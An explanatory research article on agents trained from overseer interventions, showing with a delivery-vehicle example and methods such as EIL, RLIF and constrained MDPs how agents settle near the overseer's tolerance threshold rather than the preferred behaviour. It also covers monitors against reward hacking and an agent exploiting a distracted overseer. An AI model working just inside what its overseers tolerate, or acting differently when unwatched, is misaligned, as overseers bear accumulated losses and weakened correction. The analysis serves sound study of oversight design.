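# Agents that learn an overseer's tolerance threshold and work just inside it

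## What is an overseer's tolerance threshold, and how does it enter training?

Learning from interventions is a way of training robots and other AI systems in which an overseer, either a person or another program, watches an agent work and steps in only when its behaviour gets bad enough. The agent learns to act in ways that don't prompt the overseer to step in. Intervening only when necessary saves the overseer a great deal of effort, but the training signal mostly reflects what the overseer will tolerate, which can be far from what the overseer wants.

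Suppose a remote human overseer is watching a self-driving delivery vehicle on streets full of pedestrians. The overseer would like it to drive at 20 km/h near pedestrians, is unhappy but doesn't step in at 29, and takes the controls above 30. Taking the controls is an intervention, which means stopping the agent or taking control from it. The overseer's tolerance threshold is the level of badness that triggers an intervention, in this case 30 km/h. Every speed up to 30 is in the tolerated region, which covers all behaviour that draws no intervention, whether or not the overseer likes it. Driving at 20 is the preferred behaviour, the one the overseer would rank first among everything the vehicle could do.

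The vehicle learns by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. At each moment it is in some state (its position and speed, where the pedestrians are) and takes an action (brake, hold, accelerate). After each action, it receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the vehicle's policy, its rule for choosing an action in each state, to maximize the total reward. Many methods also estimate an action value, $Q(s,a)$, which is the total future reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later rewards usually counting a little less than earlier ones. If these estimates are accurate, the vehicle only has to take the action with the highest value.

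An intervention-only reward is −1 whenever the overseer intervenes and 0 otherwise. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) train their agents on exactly these labels in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*. On a single street, if the vehicle triggers no later interventions, holding 20 or 29 km/h has an action value of 0, while holding 31 has an action value of −1. The vehicle therefore learns to stay under 30 but gets no reason to prefer 20 to 29. Adding any task reward, such as a bonus for quick deliveries, would break the tie in favour of 29.

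### Why overseers tolerate what they dislike

Why doesn't the overseer step in at 21? Mostly because stepping in is work. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, build this into a formula for the chance that a person intervenes:

$$P(\text{intervene}) = \Phi\big(Q(s,a_h) - \mathbb{E}[Q(s,a_r)] - c\big)$$

$a_h$ is the action the person would take, and $a_r$ is the robot's action, which the person must guess because it hasn't happened yet. The constant $c$ is the effort of taking over. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the expression in brackets is zero. So people will probably intervene when their own action is better than the robot's expected action by more than $c$.

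To apply this formula to the vehicle, suppose the overseer loses one point for each km/h above 20 and ten points for the effort of taking over. At 29 km/h, the overseer loses nine points to the extra speed, so taking over isn't worth the effort. At 31 km/h, the loss is eleven points, so the overseer probably takes over. The threshold is therefore 30 km/h, though the overseer still prefers 20. If taking over were easier, the threshold would be closer to 20.

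Other models define the threshold differently. In *RLIF* (2023), a robot-learning method, the simulated expert intervenes with a fixed probability, typically 0.95, whenever the value gap exceeds a set amount. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026), the expert intervenes when the sum of errors over a recent window of time crosses a threshold, which is higher for a distracted expert. Under that rule, a vehicle could reach 31 for a second without triggering an intervention.

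Real supervisors' thresholds are less clear-cut than any of these. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people with teleoperation experience each supervised a simulated robot on three tasks, and they tended to take over when the robot's progress stalled. An experienced participant in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) described giving the robot time to explore by itself and stepping in once its navigation looked inefficient. A sharp threshold at 30 km/h is therefore a useful simplification.

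### Expert Intervention Learning

*Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) turned the idealised threshold into a training method called Expert Intervention Learning (EIL). A longer version, *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021), added fuller proofs and another experiment. EIL assumes that the expert regards some set $G$ of state-action pairs as good enough. While the robot stays in $G$, the expert does not intervene, even if the expert would have acted differently. As soon as the robot leaves $G$, the expert takes over and steers it back.

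In EIL, $Q$ is a learned cost that separates good state-action pairs from bad ones, and the policy picks the action with the lowest $Q$. It is not a sum of future rewards, because the set-up contains no rewards. $G$ is the set of pairs where $Q(s,a) \le B$, so $B$ marks the threshold on the learner's own scale. Its absolute value doesn't matter, and Spencer and colleagues set it to 0.

Each stretch of driving yields up to three kinds of constraint on $Q$:

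- **Silence.** Where the expert let the robot carry on, the cost should be at or below $B$. The loss, meaning the quantity that training tries to make small, is $\max(0,\, Q(s,a) - B)$.
- **Takeover.** The expert has lost patience by the time of a takeover, so the last steps before it count as bad and their cost should be above $B$. The loss is $\max(0,\, B - Q(s,a))$.
- **Correction.** While the expert is driving, the expert's action should cost less than every alternative in the same state. The loss is $\sum_{a'} \max(0,\, Q(s,a) - Q(s,a'))$.

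Each term is zero when the cost satisfies the constraint and grows in proportion to the violation. If the learner gives 31 km/h a cost of −0.4 and the overseer takes over there, the takeover term adds 0.4 to the loss, and training raises that cost. The total loss is the silence and takeover terms plus the correction term weighted by $\lambda$, which Spencer and colleagues set to 1.

In their experiments with a small car, Spencer and colleagues labelled the last 15 steps before a takeover, about 3 metres of travel, as bad. If the delivery vehicle passes through 29 km/h while accelerating towards 31, the moments at 29 may well be labelled bad too, whereas cruising steadily at 29 is labelled good. This labelling therefore teaches the vehicle something about approaching the threshold, but not that the overseer dislikes 29.

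Training runs in rounds. In each round, the robot drives with its current policy, the new data is added to all the old data, and the learner refits $Q$ to the whole collection. Repeating this matters because a changed policy visits different states, where a score fitted to earlier driving may fail. Spencer and colleagues prove that some policy in the sequence has a loss, measured on the states that policy itself visits, no higher than the best achievable in hindsight plus an error term that shrinks towards zero with more rounds. The proof still holds if the learner discards the corrections and keeps only a yes-or-no flag for "good enough". But the guarantee is about the loss, and a vehicle that stays at 29 forever can satisfy the silence and takeover terms perfectly.

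### The driving experiments

Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale car, in simulation and on a physical track. The car chose among 64 short pre-planned manoeuvres, and its cost function was a weighted sum of a few measurements, including the distance to the nearest obstacle, the curvature of the path and whether the car crossed a boundary. The car trained separately on a straight hallway and a sharp right turn.

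Spencer and colleagues compared EIL with three other ways of imitating an expert. Behavioural cloning copies recorded demonstrations. DAgger has the expert label every state that the learner visits. HG-DAgger lets the expert take over at will, as EIL does, but learns only from what the expert does after taking over. They also constructed a small decision problem in which a learner trained this way copies the expert's recovery perfectly but still gets into the same bad state every time, because its loss doesn't penalize getting there.

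In simulation, the expert's threshold could be set to any level. EIL did best on both tasks, whether measured by the expert's labour or by the total driving. A middle level of strictness worked best. A very strict expert hardly let the car make the mistakes it could learn from, and so had to do far more of the driving. A very lax one almost never intervened, and the car learned little.

On the physical car, a human expert intervened to prevent collisions and jerky steering, and was told to be as consistent as possible. These figures are for the right turn. The sample counts show how much driving each method needed before the car consistently avoided collisions, and the last two columns describe the policy after 24 rounds.

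| Driver | Expert samples | Total samples | Jerkiness | Mean distance to obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | over 1,680 | over 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.341 m |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.437 m |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.396 m |
| Human | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.675 m |

HG-DAgger needed fewer samples than EIL here, but its car weaved because it had learned mostly from abrupt recoveries. EIL drove nearly as smoothly as the human. The last column shows that the EIL car passed obstacles at an average distance of 0.396 m, compared with 0.675 m for the human. This is what one would expect if training required only "good enough" driving, but it is weak evidence. Behavioural cloning, which used no interventions, passed even closer and never learned to avoid collisions reliably, so part of the gap may come from something the learners shared, perhaps their limited set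 of manoeuvres. The comparison also covers only one corner and one expert.

The experiment added in 2021 used a simulated racing game and an inconsistent expert, a neural network that often gave very different scores to similar-looking scenes. EIL and HG-DAgger learned fastest at first but then plateaued. When the expert's threshold keeps changing, some states are mislabeled as good or bad, and no single $Q$ fits all the labels.

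### What silence leaves out

Even a perfectly consistent overseer who only stays silent or takes over doesn't reveal which tolerated actions they prefer. Suppose the delivery vehicle can choose only among 20, 29 and 31 km/h, and $B = 0$. One possible cost function gives these speeds costs of −1, −0.2 and +0.5. Another gives them −0.2, −1 and +0.5. Both put 20 and 29 below the threshold and 31 above it, so both have a silence and takeover loss of exactly zero. The policy takes the lowest-cost action, so it drives at 20 under the first function and 29 under the second. The data can't be used to tell which function is right, because the overseer's silence gave both speeds the same label.

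Corrections help somewhat. When the overseer takes over at 31 km/h and brakes, the learner finds out that braking is best in that state. It doesn't find out what is best when cruising at 29, where the overseer never takes over, unless it generalises from one state to the other. In the EIL model, the expert also hands back control once the robot is inside $G$ again, so a correction can end at 30 km/h rather than 20.

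Pronovost and colleagues measure how much is missing by taking all the policies that minimize interventions and comparing the best and worst of them by the reward the overseer truly has in mind. If the difference is small, avoiding interventions is enough to do the task well. Only one policy remains if the overseer steps in at every departure from the preferred action, but a huge number remain, some of them useless, if the overseer objects to only a single bad action. In their simulated moon-landing task, the overseer objected only to descending too fast near the ground, and an agent trained purely to avoid interventions learned to stay away from the ground altogether. The delivery vehicle could similarly avoid interventions by never leaving the depot.

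Spencer and colleagues knew that they were giving this information up. They argue that learning a policy that is optimal everywhere requires asking the expert about every situation, which demands a lot of the expert. In driving or in handling objects, there are often several ways to do the job, and "the user doesn't really care to distinguish" among them. If so, the missing information was never worth collecting. The 2020 version says the method succeeds when the expert is consistent and "we are satisfied with simply achieving a performance threshold". The argument therefore needs an overseer who is roughly indifferent inside the tolerated region. The delivery vehicle's overseer is not indifferent, and would make some effort to get 20 instead of 29, but not as much as taking over requires.

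### Stops, takeovers and penalties

Interventions reach the learner in different forms, and how much it can recover about the overseer's wishes depends on the form.

The simplest of these signals is an emergency stop, where the overseer presses a button to end the attempt. Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019), in *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, end the training episode with no further reward as soon as the agent leaves an allowed set of states. This lowers the agent's total reward only because the agent was also earning a task reward and loses the rest of it. An agent with no reward to lose needs an explicit penalty, like the −1 that Pronovost and colleagues use. In both versions, the agent learns when the stop came and very little else. A vehicle stopped at 31 km/h gets the same −1 as one stopped at 60 km/h, so the signal doesn't distinguish between speeds above the threshold, just as it doesn't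 distinguish between speeds below it.

A takeover with correction also shows the agent what to do instead, so it is a natural starting point for teaching the preferred behaviour. EIL assumes that these recoveries are near-optimal, but in *Q-OIL*'s logs the human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9% of corrections. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot behaviour, separates human-gated methods, in which the person decides when to take over, from robot-gated ones, in which a learned rule calls the person in. One robot-gated method, ThriftyDAgger, requests help when the state is unfamiliar or failure looks likely, within a budget of human interventions. Under such a rule, the lack of a correction is weak evidence of what the person would tolerate, because they may not have been asked to step in.

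When an automated monitor applies the penalty, no human has to intervene. Another model scores the agent's finished output, and a score past some cut-off changes the training signal. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, train a small language model this way to discourage reward hacking, or exploiting a loophole to collect reward without doing the intended task. One of their monitors reads the model's internal activations and gives a score between 0 and 1. The other is a larger language model that reads the output and gives a score from 0 to 10. They set each cut-off so that it would flag about 5% of validation examples that contain no reward hacking. They then penalize flagged outputs or remove them from training.

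The threshold here comes from a tolerance for false alarms, which needn't match anyone's view of how much reward hacking is acceptable. Unlike the human who watches the vehicle, the monitor produces a finer score, which the cut-off then reduces to a yes or no.

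## Why would an agent settle near the threshold instead of at the preferred behaviour?

An overseer who stays silent up to 30 km/h gives the delivery vehicle no reason to choose between 20 and 29 km/h, so its speed depends on what other reward it receives. The table compares three possibilities by the total reward for holding one speed along a street. All the vehicle's numbers are illustrative. With an intervention-only reward, the vehicle loses one point if the overseer steps in. With a speed bonus, it earns one point per km/h and loses 100 points for an intervention. In the last column, the task reward is 20 points at 20 km/h and falls by one point for each km/h above or below that, and the vehicle again loses 100 points for an intervention.

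| Speed (km/h) | Intervention-only reward | Speed bonus | Reward that peaks at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 29 | 0 | 29 | 11 |
| 30 | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| 31 | −1 | −69 | −91 |
| 60 | −1 | −40 | −120 |

Only the vehicle with the speed bonus has an incentive to drive at 30. The vehicle whose reward peaks at 20 should stay there, and the vehicle with no task reward could end up at any tolerated speed.

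### When interventions are the only signal

If all tolerated speeds score zero, the speed the vehicle settles at depends on details of the training process, and the starting policy matters a lot. Suppose the vehicle starts at 40 km/h, and training lowers its speed by 0.7 km/h after each intervention and otherwise leaves it alone. The simplest policy-gradient methods work roughly like this, because they scale each change in the policy by the reward received, so a reward of zero produces no change. After 15 interventions the vehicle has slowed to 29.5 km/h, and it stays there because the interventions stop. With steps of 3 km/h it would stop at 28 km/h. A vehicle that starts at 12 km/h never triggers an intervention, so it stays at 12 km/h.

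An agent can settle near the threshold without gaining anything from being there. It only has to start outside the tolerated range and stop changing its behaviour when the corrections stop. That range may also have a lower limit, since the people in *Q-OIL* tended to take over when the robot stalled. If the vehicle's overseer also steps in below 8 km/h, a vehicle that starts at 3 km/h will speed up to about 8 and stay there.

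Exploration noise keeps the agent further from the threshold. During training, an agent tries somewhat random actions to find out what works. If the vehicle's actual speed varies evenly within 4 km/h of its target, a target of 29 puts it above the 30 km/h threshold three-eighths of the time, while a target of 26 never does. Training therefore brings the target down to 26, and nothing pushes it lower. If the engineers switch the noise off after training, the vehicle still aims for 26.

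The third influence is a regulariser, an extra term in the training objective that favours some policies regardless of the reward they earn. *RLIF* penalizes only the step before an intervention, with no task reward, and uses a learning algorithm built on soft actor-critic, a standard method that adds a bonus for random behaviour. With nothing else to distinguish the tolerated speeds, the vehicle would use them all about equally and average around 15 km/h. Other regularisers keep the new policy close to an earlier one. If the vehicle first learned from recorded drives spread evenly between 15 and 35 km/h, it would drop the speeds above 30, keep roughly the same spread below that, and average about 22. The recordings are the only reason this average is close to what the overseer wants.

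Spencer and colleagues also found that the outcome of training in their racing game depended heavily on the learner's initial parameters, though they attribute this to the expert's inconsistency.

It helps a little if the overseer's chance of intervening rises gradually with speed. Under Korkmaz and Bıyık's formula for when people intervene, with the same costs as before, the chance of a takeover is 50% at 30 km/h, about 16% at 29, 2% at 28 and 0.1% at 27. This gives the vehicle some reason to slow down to 27 or so. At 25 the chance is below one in a million, so in practice training would never reveal a difference between 25 and 20.

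### When the task reward rises towards the threshold

Most agents have a job to do besides avoiding interventions. Let the vehicle earn $r$ points per km/h, lose $C$ points if the overseer intervenes, and have a top speed of 60. Its total reward at speed $v$ is

$$R(v) = \begin{cases} rv & \text{if } v \le 30 \\ rv - C & \text{if } v > 30 \end{cases}$$

Below the threshold, faster is always better, so 30 beats every lower speed. Above it, the vehicle pays the same penalty at 31 as at 60, so if it's going to pay at all it should drive at 60. The choice is therefore between $30r$ and $60r - C$, and the vehicle stays at 30 provided that

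$$C > r(60 - 30).$$

With $r = 1$ and $C = 100$, it earns 30 points at the threshold and −40 at top speed. If $C$ were only 20, top speed would earn 40 points, and the vehicle would drive at 60 and put up with an intervention on every street. (This assumes that it keeps the speed bonus when the overseer takes over. If the takeover cancels the bonus, a much smaller penalty will do.)

Raising the intervention penalty $C$ from 100 to 1,000 doesn't change the best speed for a vehicle that keeps driving at 30, because the vehicle isn't incurring the penalty. The increase only strengthens its already good reason not to cross the threshold.

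### Complementary slackness

The speed bonus is an instance of the general problem of maximizing $f(x)$ subject to $g(x) \le B$, where $x$ is the agent's behaviour, $f$ is the task reward, $g$ measures how bad the behaviour is and $B$ is the threshold. This formulation assumes that interventions reduce the agent's reward enough for it to avoid them altogether.

The usual way to solve such a problem is to attach a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ to the constraint and form the Lagrangian:

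$$L(x, \lambda) = f(x) - \lambda\,(g(x) - B)$$

If the functions are reasonably well behaved and $x$ is a single number, the best allowed behaviour $x^*$ comes with a multiplier $\lambda^*$ that satisfies

$$f'(x^*) = \lambda^* g'(x^*) \quad \text{and} \quad \lambda^*\,(g(x^*) - B) = 0.$$

The second equation is called complementary slackness. A product is zero only if one of its factors is, so either $\lambda^* = 0$ and the constraint makes no difference locally, or $g(x^*) = B$ and the constraint binds, meaning the agent sits exactly at the threshold.

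*Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints* (2026) interprets the multiplier on a budget as the marginal value of relaxing that budget. For the vehicle with the speed bonus, the multiplier on the threshold is $\lambda^* = 1$, because raising the threshold from 30 to 31 would let it earn one more point. For the vehicle whose reward peaks at 20, $\lambda^* = 0$, because it wouldn't go any faster if the threshold rose.

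Which of these applies depends on what the agent would do without the constraint. For a single budget, *Budget-Constrained Causal Bandits* (2026) states that the multiplier is zero if the unconstrained best policy already respects the budget. *Model-based Constrained MDP for Budget Allocation in Sequential Incentive Marketing* (2023) uses a looser test, under which the multiplier is positive if the cheapest policy is within the budget and the most expensive one exceeds it. This test is reasonable if spending more always earns more, as it may in marketing, but it fails for the vehicle whose reward peaks at 20. Driving at 60 would exceed the limit, but the vehicle has no reason to drive that fast, so the multiplier is still zero.

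When an agent's preferred behaviour exceeds the limit, the agent usually settles at the limit, unless a behaviour further inside it earns more. Suppose the vehicle earns 40 points at 60 km/h, 22 at the limit of 30, and 25 at 20, perhaps because a gentle ride keeps the parcels intact. The overseer won't tolerate 60, so the vehicle does best at 20. This can't happen when the reward has a single peak, as it does with the speed bonus.

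### Many decisions and a limit on the total

A real vehicle makes a long series of decisions rather than choosing one speed. Reinforcement learning usually models this as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost for each action and a limit $d$ on the total. Eitan Altman's 1999 book on these processes is the standard reference. The problem becomes

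$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d,$$

where $J_r(\pi)$ and $J_c(\pi)$ are the total reward and total cost to expect from policy $\pi$, with later amounts counting a little less. If an intervention costs 1 and everything else costs 0, then $d$ is an allowance of interventions.

The link between a forbidden optimum and a binding constraint is tighter for policies than for a single choice of speed. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for processes with finitely many states and actions. If some policy respects the limit but no reward-maximizing policy does, then every best allowed policy uses up the whole allowance, so $J_c(\pi) = d$ exactly.

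The proof works by mixing policies. Suppose the overseer allows interventions on 10% of streets, and the vehicle's current policy triggers them on 4% and earns 28 points per street. Driving at 60 everywhere would earn 60 points per street but trigger an intervention on every one. If the vehicle drives at 60 on a random one street in 16 and keeps to its current policy on the rest, it triggers interventions on exactly the allowed 10% of streets and earns an average of 30 points per street. That is more than 28, so the current policy wasn't the best one. The same method works on any policy that triggers fewer interventions than the overseer allows.

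Mixing also makes the constraint bind when the reward has two peaks. With an allowance of 10%, the vehicle can drive at 20 km/h on nine streets out of ten and at 60 on the tenth, for an average of 26.5 points instead of 25. But it never drives anywhere near 30 km/h. Fan and colleagues' boundary is a limit on total cost, which isn't the same as the speed at which the overseer steps in. If the allowance is zero, the result is even less informative, since driving at 20 and driving at 29 both lead to zero interventions. The result can apply to hovering near 30 only if the cost measures speed itself, and even then the theorem is about the average.

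Other work on budgets makes the same distinction. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) notes that a limit on expected cost doesn't directly require each request to comply. *Budget-Constrained Causal Bandits* notes that individual runs can break such a limit, and adds a separate check that blocks any action the remaining budget can't cover. An overseer who takes the controls whenever the vehicle exceeds 30 reacts to single acts, so a limit on the highest cost at any moment, the subject of *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models that overseer better than a limit on the total.

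When the limit applies to an average, the best policy may need to randomize. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post that draws on Altman's book, shows this with two states, left and right. An agent on the left can stay or move right, which earns 1 point of the main reward but loses 1 point of a second reward. The expected total of the second reward must be at least zero. An agent that starts on the right gets 1 point of each. If the agent starts on the left 80% of the time and only the first step counts, its best policy is to move right with probability one quarter. The second reward then averages exactly zero and the main reward averages 0.4. Without randomizing, the best allowed policy is never to move, and the main reward averages only 0.2.

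*Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that, with $M$ constraints, some optimal policy uses at most $M$ more actions than a policy that never randomizes. With a single limit on interventions, the agent therefore needs to randomize between two actions in at most one state.

The overseer could try replacing the limit with a penalty for each unit of cost. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011) describes how to treat a constrained process as an ordinary one by including the cost, multiplied by a penalty rate, in the reward. But the right rate doesn't guarantee the right behaviour, as the same blog post explains. Suppose the overseer drops the 100-point penalty and instead deducts one point for each km/h above 30 and adds one for each km/h below it. The total is $v - (v - 30) = 30$ at every speed, so the vehicle has no reason to choose 30 over 10 or 60. At a slightly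 lower rate it drives at 60, and at a slightly higher one it stands still. The 100-point penalty kept the vehicle at 30 because it made the cost jump suddenly at the threshold.

Many training methods get around this by adjusting the penalty weight during training, raising it when the agent is over the limit and lowering it when the agent is under. *CSPO* (2026) uses a toy problem to show how these adjustments can overshoot and oscillate. A learner with an incentive to reach the limit may therefore exceed it for part of its training.

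### When the task reward peaks at the preferred behaviour

If the task reward is highest at 20 km/h, the vehicle gains nothing from driving at the other speeds the overseer would tolerate. The overseer could move the threshold to 25 or 50 km/h without changing what the trained vehicle does. Interventions might still matter early in training, before the vehicle has found the best speed, but they don't affect the speed it settles at.

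One way to get such a reward is to include the harm that the overseer worries about. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an agent and a human share a reward that counts both safety violations and the cost of involving the human. The paper proves that this set-up has a safe joint policy with minimal oversight, and that neither side can gain by switching to another safe policy. In a small grid world where its original route cut through lava, the agent learned to ask for help as it approached danger. Because entering the lava would lower its own reward, the agent had no reason to get as close as the human would allow.

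In general, then, the agent's incentive at the threshold must point outward. The task reward must still be rising as the behaviour gets worse. Fan and colleagues give a version of this condition for policies with many adjustable parameters. Let $g_r$ be the direction in which changing the parameters raises the reward fastest, $g_c$ the direction in which it raises the cost fastest, and $\delta = J_c(\pi) - d$, which is negative when the agent has allowance left. If the agent uses a fraction $\beta$ of that allowance by moving along $g_c$, its reward changes by approximately

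$$\beta\,|\delta|\,\frac{\langle g_r, g_c \rangle}{\|g_c\|^2}.$$

When the inner product $\langle g_r, g_c \rangle$ is positive, the two directions broadly agree, and the agent can gain reward by using more of its allowance. When they point in opposite directions, using more of the allowance lowers its reward. For the vehicle with the speed bonus at 20 km/h, if the cost is its speed, then $\delta = -10$ and both gradients are 1. Using half of the spare 10 km/h raises its speed to 25 km/h and its reward by 5 points. With the reward that peaks at 20 km/h, the same change lowers the reward by 5 points.

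An agent can stay clear of the threshold and still not settle at the preferred behaviour. Suppose driving faster uses more battery, and the vehicle earns $v - v^2/52$ points. This reward peaks at 26 km/h, so the vehicle settles there, where the overseer never intervenes but still isn't satisfied. If cheaper batteries change the reward to $v - v^2/100$, the peak moves to 50 and the vehicle drives at 30, even though the overseer's preferences and threshold haven't changed. To predict where an agent will settle, an overseer therefore needs to know the agent's task reward as well as the threshold.

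### What capability adds

The calculations so far assume that the vehicle knows exactly where the threshold is and can hold its speed exactly. A less capable vehicle has to stay further back. Suppose the vehicle with the speed bonus chooses a target speed $m$, but its actual speed varies around the target with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ km/h, following a normal distribution. It then does best by maximizing

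$$m - 100\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{m - 30}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal curve, so the second term is the penalty multiplied by the chance of exceeding 30. The best target is about 23.2 km/h if $\sigma = 3$, 27.3 if $\sigma = 1$, and 29.7 if $\sigma = 0.1$.

The vehicle with the least precise speed control comes closest to the preferred speed. It has the same incentive as the others to drive at 30, but it can't do so without triggering too many interventions. If an engineer improves its speed control, it will drive faster past pedestrians and trigger fewer interventions. When speed control is imprecise, a larger penalty has only a small effect. With $\sigma = 1$, raising the penalty from 100 to 1,000 lowers the best target speed by less than 1 km/h.

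An agent that is unsure where the threshold lies has reason to stay well inside it, but can move closer as it learns more about the overseer. It may also learn that the threshold varies. In Zhu and colleagues' model, a distracted expert tolerates more accumulated error before stepping in. A vehicle that can detect distraction could drive at 29 when the overseer is attentive and somewhat faster when the overseer isn't.

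There is little direct evidence on this. Fan and colleagues compared their method with two others, CRPO and ESPO, on a simulated navigation task with a cost limit. Their method estimates how far the policy's cost is from the limit and pushes the policy towards the limit from either side. It earned the highest reward and kept its cost close to the limit, while the other two settled well inside. This suggests that a learner may not reach the limit even when the optimal policy is there, and that estimating the distance can help. But the experiment covers only one task, and because the method was built to seek the limit, the result can't establish that more capable agents move there on their own.

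Fan and colleagues count unused allowance as wasted reward, which makes sense if the limit marks what the designer actually finds acceptable. But if an overseer tolerates 30 km/h and prefers 20, improving the algorithm to use more of the allowance makes the result worse for the overseer.

Greater capability helps an agent get what its reward favours, so it moves the agent towards the threshold only when the agent has an incentive to go that way. If the reward peaks at a speed of 20, a vehicle with finer control holds 20 more precisely. Finer control also gives a vehicle with no task reward no reason to prefer one tolerated speed over another.

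An agent can settle near the threshold without deceiving anyone or wanting to resist oversight. The vehicle's policy could be a table with 61 entries, one for each whole speed from 0 to 60, holding the average number of points earned at that speed. The highest entry is the one for 30, so the vehicle drives at 30. The table contains no plan and no model of the overseer, and anyone can check the vehicle's speed. If the overseer starts to intervene above 25, the penalties lower the entries for 26 to 30, and the vehicle slows to 25 without trying to avoid the correction.

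## What happens when robots are trained to avoid interventions?

A vehicle rewarded only for avoiding interventions could end up driving at any speed the overseer tolerates. Most experiments on robots that learn to avoid interventions use this kind of reward, and their results depend heavily on how strict the overseer is and what the robot learned beforehand.

### Penalising the step before an intervention

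*RLIF* trains a robot with a reward based only on interventions, penalizing the action just before the expert steps in. The idea is that people can usually spot a mistake more easily than they can correct it. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision has identified a bad situation, but hasn't demonstrated good driving. The expert can also control the robot for a few steps after intervening. *RLIF* adds those steps to the training data but doesn't explicitly train the robot to copy them.

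The simulated expert has a policy for acting and a separate value function for judging, and the two can differ greatly in quality. The chance of an intervention is

$$P(\text{intervene}) = \begin{cases} \beta & \text{if } Q^{\text{ref}}(s,a_{\text{exp}}) > Q^{\text{ref}}(s,a) + \delta \\ 1-\beta & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $a$ is the robot's action, $a_{\text{exp}}$ is the action the expert would take, and $Q^{\text{ref}}$ is the judge's estimate of each action's value. With $\beta$ at 0.95, the expert lets one violation in 20 pass and interrupts one acceptable action in 20. The experiments used a percentage in place of a fixed $\delta$. Typically, an action was acceptable if its value was at least 97% of the value of the expert's own action.

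The table gives some of the results for three simulated tasks: a two-legged walker, a one-legged hopper and a robot hand that turns a pen. A score of 100 means performing as well as a good reference policy on the first two tasks and succeeding on every attempt on the third.

| Task | Expert's own score | RLIF | RLIF with random interventions | HG-DAgger | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
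| Walker | about 110 | 109.0 | 106.5 | 53.6 | 44.5 |
| Walker | about 20 | 102.9 | 19.1 | 11.9 | 44.5 |
| Hopper | about 110 | 109.2 | 93.8 | 80.3 | 64.8 |
| Hopper | about 15 | 108.0 | 75.1 | 25.2 | 64.8 |
| Pen | about 90 | 88.5 | 42.9 | 73.5 | 54.1 |
| Pen | about 10 | 64.0 | 28.3 | 28.5 | 54.1 |

In the second row, an expert that could barely walk trained a robot that walked slightly better than the reference policy. HG-DAgger, which copies the expert's corrections, did worse than the expert.

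But this expert, though bad at walking, judged when to step in using a value function trained on data from a strong policy, which scores about 110. HG-DAgger's expert had no value function and stepped in when the robot's action differed too much from its own. When the value function was trained on data from a policy that scores about 10, RLIF's result with the same weak walker fell from 102.9 to 33.6. That is still better than HG-DAgger's result but worse than copying demonstrations.

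The hopper results with random interventions are also odd. The robot scored 75.1 with the weakest expert, even though random interventions carry no information about how well it is doing. Part of that score must have another source, and the recorded expert trajectories that training started with are a likely one. They all had a reward of 0, so this data never penalized acting like the expert.

RLIF also worked with a human overseer. A camera-guided robot arm had to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, and a person could take control by touching a 3D mouse. After six rounds, which took about 20 minutes, the arm succeeded in every test trial. On a second task, unfolding a piece of cloth, it succeeded in 95% of trials after seven rounds. Because the operator intervened whenever the robot seemed to be doing the task poorly, the robot couldn't avoid interventions for long without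 doing the task.

### Small tolerated losses add up

*RLIF* includes a theorem that limits how bad the learned policy can be:

$$V^* - V^{\tilde\pi} \le \min\{V^* - V^{\text{ref}},\; V^* - V^{\text{exp}}\} + \frac{\delta\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

The left side is the loss. $V^*$ is the total reward the best possible policy would earn on the true task, and $V^{\tilde\pi}$ is the total for a policy that avoids interventions as well as possible. On the right, $V^{\text{ref}}$ and $V^{\text{exp}}$ are the totals for the policy the expert judges by and the policy the expert acts by. Only the better of these two matters, so an expert who acts clumsily but judges well does little harm.

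The last term is the loss due to the expert's tolerance. $\delta$ is the largest loss of value the expert tolerates in a single action. $\varepsilon$ is how often the learned policy chooses a different action from the expert's policies (the larger of the two disagreement rates). $\gamma$ is the discount factor, so a reward one step later counts $\gamma$ times as much.

The division by $1-\gamma$ accounts for repeated lapses, each of which the expert judges as a one-off. This is because $Q^{\text{ref}}$ is the value of an action if the robot follows the reference policy from then on. A robot that lapses at every step loses up to $\delta$ now, $\gamma\delta$ at the next step, $\gamma^2\delta$ at the one after, and so on, for a total of up to $\delta/(1-\gamma)$.

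Suppose the reference policy is perfect, each step earns between 0 and 1 point, and $\gamma = 0.99$. The best possible total is then $1/(1-0.99) = 100$ points. With $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the robot can lose $0.05/0.01 = 5$ of those points without ever exceeding the tolerance. Each lapse loses only 0.05% of the total, but together the lapses add up to 5%.

With $\delta = 1$, the permitted loss is all 100 points, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The experiments used an even looser tolerance of 3% of the value per action, which at a discount of 0.99 lets the permitted losses add up to three times the total value. $\varepsilon$ hardly tightens the bound in these tasks, because two policies that choose from a continuous range of movements almost never pick exactly the same movement. The theorem therefore can't explain why the walker did so well.

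Losses also add up for the delivery vehicle's overseer, so a threshold that makes sense for a single act can be far too lax when the act is repeated. At 29 km/h, the overseer loses nine points on each street, one point less than the loss from a takeover. After 100 streets, the overseer has lost 900 points. If one takeover would have taught the vehicle to hold 20 km/h from then on, it would have been worth doing on the first street.

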